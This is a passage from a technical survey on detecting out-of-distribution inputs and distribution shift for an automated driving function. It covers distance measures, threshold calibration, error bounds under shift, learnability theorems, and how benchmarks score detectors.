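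Here D_c uses the mean of class c, while D₀ uses the mean and covariance of all the training data, ignoring the class labels. The detector takes the smallest R over the classes. A scooter rider might have a squared distance of 40 to the nearest class and 15 to the data as a whole, so R is 25. A night image of a lorry might have distances of 90 and 85, so R is only 5. The subtraction removes whatever makes an input unusual for every class, so new classes stand out more clearly. This could be a disadvantage for the motorway function, since nightfall changes every image and the subtraction may cancel that change.

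### From one batch of inputs to another

Other measures compare a whole window of recent readings with the training data. Let F(x) be the share of training readings at or below x, and G(x) the same share for the window. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

KS = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

The Wasserstein distance, for a single attribute, is the whole area between them:

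W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

If the two sets of readings were piles of sand, W would be the smallest average distance the sand could travel to turn one pile into the other. The same description applies to several attributes at once.

The Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of the two samples:

Fr = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

For one attribute, the Fréchet distance is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Two samples with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ therefore have a distance of zero, even if one has a single peak and the other has two.

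Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that equals 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how far apart two readings can be and still count as similar. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent training readings, y and y′ are independent readings from the window, and E stands for an average. The result is large when readings resemble others from their own sample much more than they resemble readings from the other one. According to DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software library, MMD with this kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, though its computing cost grows with the square of the sample size.

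Only some of these measures level off as a shift grows. In the table, rainfall has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm/h in both samples, and only the mean of the second sample rises. The MMD bandwidth is also 1.5 mm/h.

| Rise in mean rainfall | KS | MMD² | Wasserstein | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/h | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2 mm/h | 4 |
| 6 mm/h | 0.95 | 1.07 | 6 mm/h | 36 |
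| 16 mm/h | 1.00 | 1.15 | 16 mm/h | 256 |

KS cannot exceed 1, and MMD² levels off at about 1.15 here. Both are sensitive to small shifts but barely distinguish a large shift from an enormous one, which makes them harder to use for separating near from far shift. The Wasserstein distance (W) keeps growing with the size of the shift, but a single faulty reading can dominate it. One false reading of 600 mm/h in a window of 60 otherwise ordinary readings adds almost 10 mm/h to W and at most 1/60 to KS.

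The KS test is also less sensitive in the tails of a distribution, where most ODD limits lie. For extreme weather, DataEval recommends the Anderson-Darling test, which gives the tails more weight but may also react to noise there that doesn't affect the model.

Comparing one attribute at a time can miss a change in how attributes combine. If vehicles in service stopped slowing down in rain, the distributions of rainfall and speed could each stay the same while fast driving in heavy rain became common. MMD on both attributes together would detect this change, as would a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart, which DataEval offers as an alternative. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has found no shift.

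### From current conditions to the limits of the ODD

None of these distances uses the specification, but the margin between a reading and its limit does. For an attribute with current value x and upper limit L, the scaled margin is

m = (L − x) / s

where the scale s converts km/h and mm/h into a common unit. Because the motorway function's specification joins its conditions with "and", the smallest margin decides. If it is negative, the vehicle is outside the ODD. The choice of s cannot change that result, but it does affect which limit looks closest.

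Suppose the vehicle is driving at 54 km/h in rain of 9.5 mm/h, which is 6 km/h below the speed limit and 0.5 mm/h below the rain limit. Divided by the standard deviations in the training data, these margins are 0.75 and 0.33, so the rain limit is closer. But if rain can strengthen by 1 mm/h per minute and the vehicle can gain 2 km/h per second, it could reach the rain limit in 30 seconds and the speed limit in 3, so the speed limit is closer in time. Time is probably the more useful scale, since a vehicle needs time to stop or hand over control. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that ISO 34503 calls for one of these responses when the vehicle reaches the "ODD border", a term the standard doesn't directly define.

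Another solution is to rescale every attribute to the same range, as Christensen and colleagues do. They prove that the domain they derive from recordings is then the same whether speeds are in km/h or miles per hour, provided the ends of the range are converted too. The choice of range is still arbitrary. If engineers extend the rain scale from 0–20 mm/h to 0–40 mm/h, each mm/h counts half as much.

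The scale also determines whether a given threshold works, even when the score ranks conditions well. In one test on artificial domains, Christensen and colleagues compared bell widths fixed in advance with widths calibrated to the spacing of the records. Both ranked conditions well, but at an affinity threshold of 0.5, the overlap with the true domain was at most 0.294 for the fixed widths and at least 0.859 for the calibrated ones.

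Yahiaoui and colleagues' detector avoids scaling by counting the bounds that an input breaks. It draws boxes around groups of training records, from the smallest to the largest value of each feature, and counts the broken bounds of the best-fitting box. Applied to the motorway function's limits, the same count would be 1 for a speed of 160 km/h in dry weather and 2 for 61 km/h in rain of 10.1 mm/h, so the second case would score higher although it is milder.

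### Thresholds from in-distribution data

Engineers usually set a detector's threshold without OOD examples. They score a set of in-distribution records and place the threshold at a quantile of the scores, such as the 95th percentile. With a nearest-neighbour score, they have to leave each record out of the comparison set while scoring it, or the record would be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) calibrates three scores this way to identify new shapes that its neural network is unlikely to simulate well.

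Setting a threshold at a quantile fixes only the rate of false alarms on data like the calibration data. To compare detectors, benchmark researchers often set each one to accept 95 per cent of in-distribution inputs and then count how many OOD inputs it also accepts. On a vehicle with a camera that takes 10 images a second, the same setting would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average, so engineers would need a threshold that flags fewer inputs or a rule that combines alarms over time.

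Conformal p-values add a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Suppose n held-out records have scores s₁ to sₙ, and a higher score means a more unusual record. Then

p(x) = (1 + number of records with sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 records score at least as high as a new input, its p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. A detector that flags every input with p ≤ 0.05 has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an in-distribution input. This bound holds if the records and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Calibration frames from a few long drives break this condition because frames from the same drive resemble each other more than they resemble frames from the next one.

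Christensen and colleagues set a conformal threshold on their affinity score. In the collision-avoidance test, the threshold was 0.9923 for the vertical component and 0.9861 for the horizontal one. A state with an affinity of 0.98 falls below both thresholds and would be outside both domains, so it would be a serious mistake to read the affinity as the probability that conditions are safe.

### Significance and size

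Engineers often use a two-sample test for a batch of data. It gives the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. For MMD, DataEval estimates this probability by pooling the two samples, splitting the pool at random many times and recomputing the distance each time. A low probability is evidence that the distributions differ, but the difference may be tiny.

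Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.1 apart have a KS distance of 0.04. For two samples of n readings each, the critical value at the 5 per cent level is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 for 100 readings and 0.019 for 10,000. The same distance of 0.04 is therefore far below the critical value for 100 readings but about twice the critical value for 10,000. For the motorway function, this shift would correspond to a change of 0.15 mm/h in mean rainfall, which is too small to count as a new operating condition.

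A test can also miss a large shift if the samples are small. A rise of 2 mm/h in mean rainfall gives a KS distance of 0.50, but with 10 readings in each sample the critical value is about 0.6.

One of DataEval's tests counts at most 75 images, however large the batch is, to avoid reporting very small shifts in large batches. The test uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. It compares the average rebuilding error in a batch with the average on the training data. With the cap, the batch average has to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations before the test reports a shift. Without it, a rise of 0.016 standard deviations would be enough in a batch of 10,000. A more direct method is to report the distance with its margin of error and set the threshold on the distance itself. Someone then has to decide how large a shift matters,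 because a significance level cannot determine that.

### Where near ends and far begins

A near/far split needs two thresholds, one between in-distribution and near and another between near and far. In-distribution data can set only the first, because moving further into the tail of in-distribution scores just makes that threshold stricter. Conformal p-values have the same limit. With 999 held-out records, every input that scores above the highest of them gets a p-value of 0.001, no matter how far above.

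Benchmark researchers mostly avoid the second threshold by grading whole datasets, either with fixed rules or, in one case, by clustering the datasets by distance. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses four levels for text classification. Close-OOD texts belong to new classes within a familiar category, and mid-OOD texts to new categories in the same dataset. Far-OOD texts come from another dataset, and very-far-OOD texts are computer-generated gibberish. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark of medical records, splits one dataset by a feature such as age or sex to get near-OOD data and uses a different dataset for far-OOD. It also multiplies one feature by 10, 100 or 1,000, which seems to turn near-OOD records gradually into far-OOD ones, with nothing to mark the boundary between them.

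No published source appears to define near and far by distance thresholds relative to an ODD, but engineers could build such a scheme from existing methods. They could set the first threshold by quantile calibration. They would have to choose the second, preferably by tying it to required performance, as *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* proposed. They could use Shakeri's test to determine the border of the ODD. They would record the OOD and ODD results separately, because data can be OOD for the model but inside the ODD, as Hodge and colleagues' map shows.

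Christensen and colleagues come closest to a complete scheme, because their affinity score has both a membership threshold and a lower ceiling for known forbidden conditions. Engineers have to choose the ceiling, since aviation's assurance levels don't specify a number for it. But the score measures closeness to recorded conditions rather than to the limits of a written ODD. The warning zones they suggest also have no values yet.

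For the motorway function, we treat rain and speed as independent normal variables with the means and standard deviations given earlier. The first threshold is the 95 per cent quantile of the Mahalanobis distance, which is 2.45 for two variables. The second threshold, 5, is arbitrary. In-distribution conditions would exceed it about once in 270,000 cases, but only if the normal model holds that far out, and checking that would take a huge dataset. The ODD still requires rain of at most 10 mm/h and a speed of at most 60 km/h.

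| Rain (mm/h) | Speed (km/h) | Distance | Band by distance | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 45 | 3.67 | near | inside |
| 20 | 45 | 10.67 | far | outside |
| 4 | 62 | 2.13 | in-distribution | outside |
| 4 | 0 | 5.63 | far | inside |
| 0 | 45 | 2.67 | near | inside |

Rain of 9.5 mm/h is near-OOD in the operational sense and rain of 20 mm/h is far-OOD, as they should be. But at 62 km/h the vehicle violates its specification and the detector does not flag this. At a standstill in a traffic jam, the distance is in the far band, although the specification sets no minimum speed. The detector also raises an alarm on the dry motorway, because a normal distribution models rainfall poorly.

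No single threshold can match both the rain limit and the speed limit. At the average speed, the rain limit is at a distance of 4, while in average rain, the speed limit is at a distance of 1.88.

The numbers also don't carry over to other detectors. With 100 independent features instead of two attributes, the 95 per cent quantile is about 11.2, so a distance of 5 would be well below it. A real camera detector would measure distance between image features rather than between readings of rain and speed.

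### Requirements on the detector's boundary

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, set out how a detector's boundary should relate to the specification. They use the term "human-specified operational domain" for the part of the input space in which people expect the system to work, which is close to an ODD expressed in terms of inputs. They state four requirements:

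1. The inputs that the detector accepts as in-distribution must all lie inside the human-specified domain.
2. If the system is uncertain about a prediction and reports this, its output counts as correct.
3. If the system is certain, its error rate must be below a fixed limit, ε.
4. If the network is uncertain about an input, the detector must reject that input.

The second and third requirements together keep the system's error rate below ε. The first and fourth constrain the detector, and engineers can check them separately because neither depends on how the human-specified domain overlaps with the region where the network is certain.

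In the motorway example, the threshold of 2.45 fails the first requirement because it accepts speeds of up to 64.6 km/h. The largest threshold that passes is 1.875, at which the accepted region just reaches 60 km/h. But that threshold would reject about 17 per cent of ordinary conditions, most of which are permitted. It would be better to accept an input only when both the ODD monitor and the OOD detector accept it. This satisfies the first requirement as long as the monitor's readings are right, so engineers can choose the detector's threshold to suit the network.

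Cheng and colleagues point out that an image-based detector cannot check every kind of limit. If the domain is Munich, a standard detector is unlikely to distinguish it from other German cities. They therefore recommend describing the domain by attributes such as weather and the features of pedestrians. A satellite position would also show whether the vehicle is in Munich, which is another reason to keep a separate ODD monitor.

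The first and fourth requirements restrict only what the detector accepts, so a detector that rejects everything meets both. A usable specification also needs a limit on false alarms, such as a quantile of in-distribution scores.

Proving properties of neural networks formally is difficult, so Cheng and colleagues propose statistical tests on data from a fleet, perhaps collected over a year. The data must include conditions outside the human-specified domain, or the tests could not expose a detector that wrongly accepts those conditions. They suggest selling the sensors first as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners will use in all reasonable conditions. They would measure certainty by making small random changes to an input and looking at the predictions for the altered copies, rather than relying on the network's own confidence. The paper is a short proposal without experiments.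 Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 independent accepted inputs without a single error.

### Thresholds from a safety target

Cheng and colleagues also suggest choosing the threshold by its effect on performance. It may be enough to show that the network's error rate is below ε on the inputs accepted at that threshold. Unlike a quantile, this ties the threshold to the network's error rate, but it requires labelled test data, including some from unusual conditions.

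Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, set noise thresholds for Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. They added noise of strength 10, 30, 50 and 70 to camera images from 1,996 real driving clips. The safe threshold was the strongest noise at which the average error of the predicted path stayed within 15 per cent of the error on clean images. Over all the clips, it was 50. At 70, the average error on the clips with a scenario label was 2.214 metres, just over the limit of 2.209.

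The thresholds differed between driving situations. The error stayed within the limit even at 70 for stop signals, intersections, passing and right turns, but only up to 50 for lane keeping and following another vehicle. Some of these differences are uncertain. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj resampled the clips, the threshold for stop signals was 70 in only 56 per cent of the resamples. Part of the gap may also arise because the limit is proportional to the error on clean images, which allows 37 centimetres of extra error at stop signals and 20 in lane keeping.

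Failures could be severe even where the threshold was high. The model writes an explanation of each action, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj looked at the cases in which noise, fog or a change in brightness altered the explanation. At stop signals, 11.8 per cent of these cases were in the two groups with the largest deviations from the original path, compared with 2.9 per cent in lane keeping. They conclude that a specification should give both a threshold and a measure of severity for each situation. But their thresholds apply to the strength of the noise, which a vehicle would still need a way to measure while driving.

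A safety target can also supply several thresholds. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* proposes five levels, from In-Distribution to Very Far OOD, each with its own required performance. The idea comes from safety integrity levels, which industries use to grade tolerable failure rates. In the general standard IEC 61508, the levels for equipment in occasional use run from about one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000. Testers would measure a model's performance at each OOD level on real samples and perhaps artificial ones.

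The proposal gives no numerical boundaries between the levels. It mentions measures such as the Mahalanobis distance, but suggests that certifiers may only be able to judge the levels qualitatively, as the car industry already judges the severity and likelihood of a hazard. A car company and a certifier could easily disagree about whether a snowstorm is Far or Very Far.

The target for the motorway function is at most 1 missed vehicle per 1,000 frames. Suppose there are only three bands, with 95 per cent of frames in-distribution, 4.9 per cent near and 0.1 per cent far, and miss rates of 0.5, 5 and 200 per 1,000 frames respectively. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.049 × 5 + 0.001 × 200, or about 0.92 per 1,000, which meets the target. If far frames became ten times as common and near frames fell to 4 per cent, the rate would be about 2.7, which exceeds the target. The calculation depends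 on a measured or proven error bound for each band and a sound estimate of how often each band occurs.

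## What theory proves about small and large shifts

Engineers can use testing to bound the error in a band of distance only where they can reproduce the conditions. For other bands, they would need a theorem. Several theorems relate distance to error, and others address whether a detector can learn to recognise OOD data. Almost all of them depend on an assumption about data that nobody has collected yet, and that assumption may or may not be plausible for a road vehicle.

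### From distance to average error

The simplest theorem starts from a limit on how fast the loss can change. The loss is a number for how wrong the model's output is on one input, such as the gap in metres between the predicted lane line and the true one. It has a Lipschitz constant L if moving an input by a distance d changes the loss by at most L × d. Let R(P) be the average loss when inputs come from a distribution P. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for any two distributions P and Q

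|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ L × W₁(P, Q)

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the sand has to travel.

The proof uses a theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein. It states that W₁(P, Q) is the largest difference between the averages under P and Q of any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The loss ℓ divided by L is such a function, so

|R(Q) − R(P)| = L × |E_Q[ℓ/L] − E_P[ℓ/L]| ≤ L × W₁(P, Q)

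The sand analogy gives the same result more directly. Moving a grain a distance d changes its loss by at most L × d. The average of d over all the grains is W₁, so the average loss changes by at most L × W₁.

Engineers can use the bound to convert the largest rise in average loss they will accept into a limit on distance. If L is 0.5 and they can accept a rise of 0.03, they can accept any shift up to W₁ = 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06. Suppose rain is the only attribute, rescaled from 0–20 mm/h to 0–1. The loss then rises by at most 0.025 per mm/h, and a distance of 0.06 corresponds to a rise of 1.2 mm/h in mean rainfall.

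Kuhn and colleagues apply the inequality to the gap between a finite sample and the distribution it was drawn from. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) applies it to a model trained on one distribution and used on another, and separately bounds the error due to a limited number of training examples.

Improving the bound in general requires more information than L and the distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that under certain conditions the worst distribution within a distance δ raises the average loss by exactly L × δ. These conditions hold, for example, when the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate as the input moves ever further away.

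A usable L is hard to find. A plain error count doesn't have one, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when an image crosses the border between two classes. Engineers can use a smoother loss instead, but its L may be very large for a deep network. If each of 20 layers can at most double the difference between two inputs, that fact alone guarantees only that L is at most 2²⁰, or about a million. With an L of a million, a tolerated rise of 0.03 allows a distance of only about 0.00000003. The true L is probably much lower, since one pair of inputs is unlikely to be stretched by the maximum at every layer, but the engineers would have to prove that.

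According to *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024), a weaker condition is enough, which limits how fast the loss changes between a recorded example and any other input, rather than between any two inputs. This helps a little, but the limit must still hold for inputs that nobody has recorded, so an L estimated inside the ODD can be badly wrong outside it. For example, tests of the motorway function in rain of up to 10 mm/h might show a slow, steady rise in loss, but at 14 mm/h standing water might hide the lane lines and make the loss jump.

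The distance is also hard to measure. Kuhn and colleagues report that when engineers know only that the data lie in a bounded region with m dimensions, the error of an estimate from N samples shrinks no faster than N^(−1/m). At that rate, halving the error takes 8 times as many samples for three attributes and about 10³⁰ times as many for 100 image features. The bound is much more practical for a few measured attributes than for camera data.

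### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David and colleagues (2010) found a bound that doesn't need L. It comes from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution (the source, S) and used on another (the target, T). Let H be the set of all models that the training method could produce. For a model h in H that makes yes-or-no decisions, the error rates ε satisfy

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

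As *UDALM* (2021) explains, the first term is the error on the source, which training on source data should keep small. The second term, ½ d, measures the divergence between the two distributions. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The third term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that a single model in H can reach. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that λ is zero if the correct labelling rule is the same for the source and the target and belongs to H.

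The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that reaches λ. If h is wrong on an input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, which gives the first line:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + Pr_T[h ≠ h*]

≤ ε_T(h*) + Pr_S[h ≠ h*] + ½ d(S, T)

≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h*) + ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T)

The second line replaces disagreement on the target with disagreement on the source, and the two differ by at most ½ d. The third line holds because two models can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ. With a source error of 0.1 per cent, a ½ d of 2 per cent and a λ of 0.4 per cent, the target error is at most 2.5 per cent.

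Ben-David and colleagues also gave a version that counts every difference between the distributions, including those that no model in H could respond to. *Pseudo-Trilateral Adversarial Training for Domain Adaptive Traversability Prediction* (2023) cites their objections that this distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples and that it inflates the bound unnecessarily. Restricting the comparison to models in H solves both problems if H is small.

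With deep networks, H is huge and most of that advantage disappears. H very likely contains two networks that agree on nearly every daytime image and disagree on nearly every night image, since brightness alone separates the two kinds of image. Then ½ d is close to 1, and the bound permits an error rate of almost 100 per cent, even for a model that works well at night. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* also points out that the divergence is hard to estimate, because it requires a search over all pairs of models. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes the bound as a trade-off that includes the complexity of H. A smaller H gives a lower divergence, but it may contain no model that does well in both domains, which raises λ.

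Engineers cannot measure λ without labelled data from the target, which they lack before deployment, but they cannot ignore it either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the divergence may not be enough when no model has a low error on both the source and the target. The clearest case is concept shift, such as when a sign's meaning changes but its appearance doesn't. The divergence is then zero, but every model is wrong about the sign either before or after the change.

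### Large harm inside the ODD

Neither bound refers to the ODD, and a shift can greatly increase the error rate while staying inside it. Suppose the motorway function has an error rate of 0.1 per cent in dry weather and 5 per cent in heavy rain, all of it below the ODD's limit of 10 mm/h. If heavy rain makes up 5 per cent of driving, the average error is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5, or 0.345 per cent. If it makes up 60 per cent, the average is 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.60 × 5, or 3.04 per cent, which is almost nine times as high.

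The Lipschitz bound is exact in this example. If dry weather is coded as 0 and heavy rain as 1, the error rate rises by 0.049 over a distance of 1, so L is 0.049. Changing 55 per cent of driving from dry weather to heavy rain is a Wasserstein distance of 0.55, and 0.049 × 0.55 equals the rise in error from 0.345 to 3.04 per cent. Engineers who could accept a rise of half a percentage point would set the threshold at 0.005 / 0.049, or about 0.10, and heavy rain could then grow from 5 to about 15 per cent of driving. The example is close to ideal for a distance threshold because it has a single attribute and a known error rate in each condition.

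If nobody can limit how often it rains, the engineers need a limit on the error in each condition. The average error can't exceed the error in the worst condition, here 5 per cent in heavy rain, and it reaches that value when a vehicle drives only in that condition. Kuhn and colleagues define worst-case risk as the highest average loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the data. Over all distributions on the ODD, whatever their distance from the data, the worst-case risk is the error in the worst permitted condition.

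A test average can conceal this. An average error rate of 0.345 per cent meets a target of at most 1 per cent, but the function will miss that target on any route where heavy rain makes up more than about 18 per cent of driving. Its engineers could improve the model in heavy rain, lower the rain limit in the ODD, or keep the limit and restrict the function to drier routes. With the last option, the safety claim would depend on a weather forecast.

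Which condition is worst depends on how finely the engineers divide the ODD. The 5 per cent error rate in heavy rain could be an average of 3.3 per cent by day and 20 per cent by night, if a tenth of the rainy test frames came from night drives. If the engineers divide the ODD down to single frames, the model is either right or wrong on each one, so the worst error rate is 100 per cent for any imperfect model. In practice, the amount of testing required limits how finely they can divide it long before that point. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free inputs per condition, so doing this for all 59,049 combinations of ten three-valued attributes would take about 177 million inputs.

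An OOD detector that scores one image at a time may miss this kind of shift, because each rainy frame resembles rainy frames in the training data. A measure that compares whole windows of frames is more likely to detect it.

### When a detector can learn to recognise unseen data

A vehicle that cannot bound its error in unfamiliar conditions could at least detect them and hand over control. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when a detector can learn to recognize OOD inputs from in-distribution data alone. In their model, a share α of the inputs in operation comes from some OOD distribution and the rest from the training distribution. In the simplest version, with a single in-distribution class, the risk is the probability that the detector misclassifies an input, either by missing an OOD input or by raising a false alarm. Detection is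 learnable if a single method's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the training data grow, for every permitted OOD distribution.

If OOD data can come from any distribution, no method succeeds, except with trivial detectors that accept every input or reject every input. This is because the in-distribution and OOD distributions can overlap, meaning that both can produce some of the same inputs. In the extreme case, where the two distributions are identical, accepting everything avoids errors on in-distribution data and rejecting everything avoids errors on OOD data, but every detector has a risk of 0.5 when α is 0.5. With partial overlap, the best decision on an ambiguous input depends on α. The detector should accept the input if OOD data are rare and reject it if they are common, but the training data contain no information about how common OOD data are.

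*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to AUC, the usual benchmark score. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random in-distribution input as more familiar than a random OOD one, with ties counting half. AUC doesn't depend on α, but similar impossibility results hold for it.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the available detectors can accept infinitely many inputs, can reject any given input, and have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. It is finite for ordinary neural networks of a fixed size, and in supervised learning a finite value normally guarantees that learning works. For fully connected networks, detection is learnable in all non-overlapping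 cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the result gives developers little practical assurance.

Their positive results assume more about the unseen data. One covers the common case where developers have a limited number of training distributions. If inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can be nearly the best possible on both the training data and every OOD distribution that might accompany them. Another assumes that one of the available detectors is perfect and that an equal mixture of training and unseen data has a density between two fixed limits, which prevents the unseen data from concentrating on a few inputs.

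### A gap between familiar and unfamiliar data

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) separates two meanings of "learnable". In uniform learning, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for any permitted pair of distributions. In non-uniform learning, the method eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of examples depends on the training distribution and may have no upper limit. The table gives the paper's results for different assumptions about the unseen data.

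| Assumption about unseen OOD data | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never coincide with in-distribution inputs, but may come arbitrarily close | impossible | impossible |
| Stay more than a known distance τ from every in-distribution input | possible | possible if in-distribution inputs span at most a known width R |
| Never coincide with in-distribution inputs, and either their density or the in-distribution density changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | possible | possible with the same limit on width |
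| Lie outside a convex region filled by the in-distribution data | possible if the in-distribution data have a density | impossible with two or more attributes |

The second row is the far-OOD assumption, which Fang and colleagues also define. Garov and Chaudhuri's detector for this case accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, because all OOD inputs are more than τ from every training example. Its only errors are false alarms on in-distribution inputs in regions the training data missed, and these become rarer as the data grow. Without a limit on width, the number of examples needed has no upper bound, since the training distribution could consist of any number of separate clusters.

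To find a sufficient number of examples, the proof divides the space into small cubes whose opposite corners are τ apart. For n attributes, the number of cubes, M, is less than (2√n × R/τ)ⁿ. One training example in a cube is enough for the detector to accept the whole cube. To keep false alarms below a rate ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to collect

N = (M/ε) × ln(M/δ)

examples. The paper prints ε in place of δ inside the logarithm, but the preceding step of the proof implies δ.

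Suppose the in-distribution inputs span ten times the gap, so that R/τ is 10, and both ε and δ are 0.05. With two attributes, M is at most 800 and about 155,000 examples are enough. With ten attributes the formula gives about 9 × 10²⁰ examples, and with 100 image features about 10²³⁴. These are upper bounds on the number needed, and real images probably occupy a tiny part of the feature space, so a detector may need far fewer. But the theorem can't justify a threshold for a camera detector at any realistic sample size.

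The method also needs the right τ. Engineers who assume a gap of 2 when the true gap is 1 will accept some OOD inputs, and they cannot detect the mistake from in-distribution data alone.

The guarantee disappears when there is no gap between the two sets of inputs, so that they can touch without overlapping. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, for every learning method, some pair of non-overlapping distributions gives an expected risk of at least α(1 − α). If 10 per cent of inputs are OOD, this lower bound is 0.09. A detector that accepts everything has a risk of 0.10, so in the worst case learning reduces the risk by at most 0.01.

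In the proof, the training inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a very narrow gap that contains the only OOD value. A limited sample would probably have no values in that interval even if there were no gap, so the detector has no evidence of where the gap is or whether it exists. If the detector accepts values between its training examples, it will accept the OOD value too, and if it rejects them, it will raise false alarms almost everywhere. The example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, because it works with detectors that have a VC dimension of only 1.

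If the supports overlap, the lowest achievable risk is above zero. In some cases, a method can still get close to that minimum if it is given α, which cannot be determined from the training data.

The third row of the table allows detection without a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri assume Hölder continuity, which limits how much a density f can differ between two inputs x and y:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × |x − y|^γ

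The OOD density is zero at every in-distribution input, so at a distance r from one it can be at most C × r^γ. With C = 2 and γ = 1, the OOD density 0.01 away from a training example is at most 0.02. A detector that accepts only small neighbourhoods of its examples will therefore accept very little OOD data. This is encouraging for near-OOD detection, whose feasibility Fang and colleagues had called an open question. But developers have to know C and γ in advance. The assumption that the OOD density changes gradually also excludes a new hazard that always looks the same, such as one model of scooter in one colour.

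Convexity is a poor assumption for many ODDs. It requires that any mixture of two permitted conditions is also permitted. The ISO draft's example of a lower speed limit in rain violates this. The specification permits 70 km/h with no rain and 40 km/h with 10 mm/h of rain, but it forbids the midpoint, 55 km/h with 5 mm/h of rain.

The far-OOD assumption has a similar problem at the border of an ODD. The motorway function's ODD allows rain up to 10 mm/h, so if engineers count everything outside the ODD as OOD, the gap is zero. They could create a gap by training on rain up to 10 mm/h and claiming detection only above 12, but vehicles will still meet rain of 11 mm/h. A shift that is far in the operational sense may therefore not be far in the sense of these theorems. An ODD monitor avoids this problem for attributes it can measure, because the specification defines the border and the monitor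 doesn't have to learn it.

The impossibility results describe the worst case, in which an adversary who knows the learning method picks the distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri note that there is no such adversary when researchers evaluate detectors, and that popular benchmark datasets may have convenient properties such as a clear gap. They suspect that average-case analysis would give more positive results. They also suggest giving the detector a batch of unlabelled inputs from operation, from which it could estimate α.

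## Benchmark experiments on near and far detection

No detector can recognise every possible kind of OOD data, but one may still work well on the kinds that occur. Benchmark experiments measure how well detectors do on image collections that researchers have chosen. Near-OOD images are usually harder to detect than far-OOD ones, but with more exceptions than the names suggest, and researchers have changed their minds about which collections count as near.

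### How a benchmark scores a detector

The in-distribution data is the collection that the network learns to classify. A common choice is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images of ten kinds of object, such as cats and lorries, and 10,000 test images. Researchers remove any picture of a training class from the OOD collections, because otherwise accepting a picture of a cat would be counted as an error. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark in *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed 1,207 images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small object photographs, and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes.

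The detector gives every test image a familiarity score and accepts the images that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of in-distribution images it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD images it accepts. Because "positive" means in-distribution, a false positive is a missed OOD image rather than a false alarm.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second for all thresholds. It is the same quantity as the AUC that Fang and colleagues analysed, the probability that a random in-distribution image gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD image. For example, if three in-distribution images score 9, 7 and 4, and two OOD images score 5 and 2, the in-distribution image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

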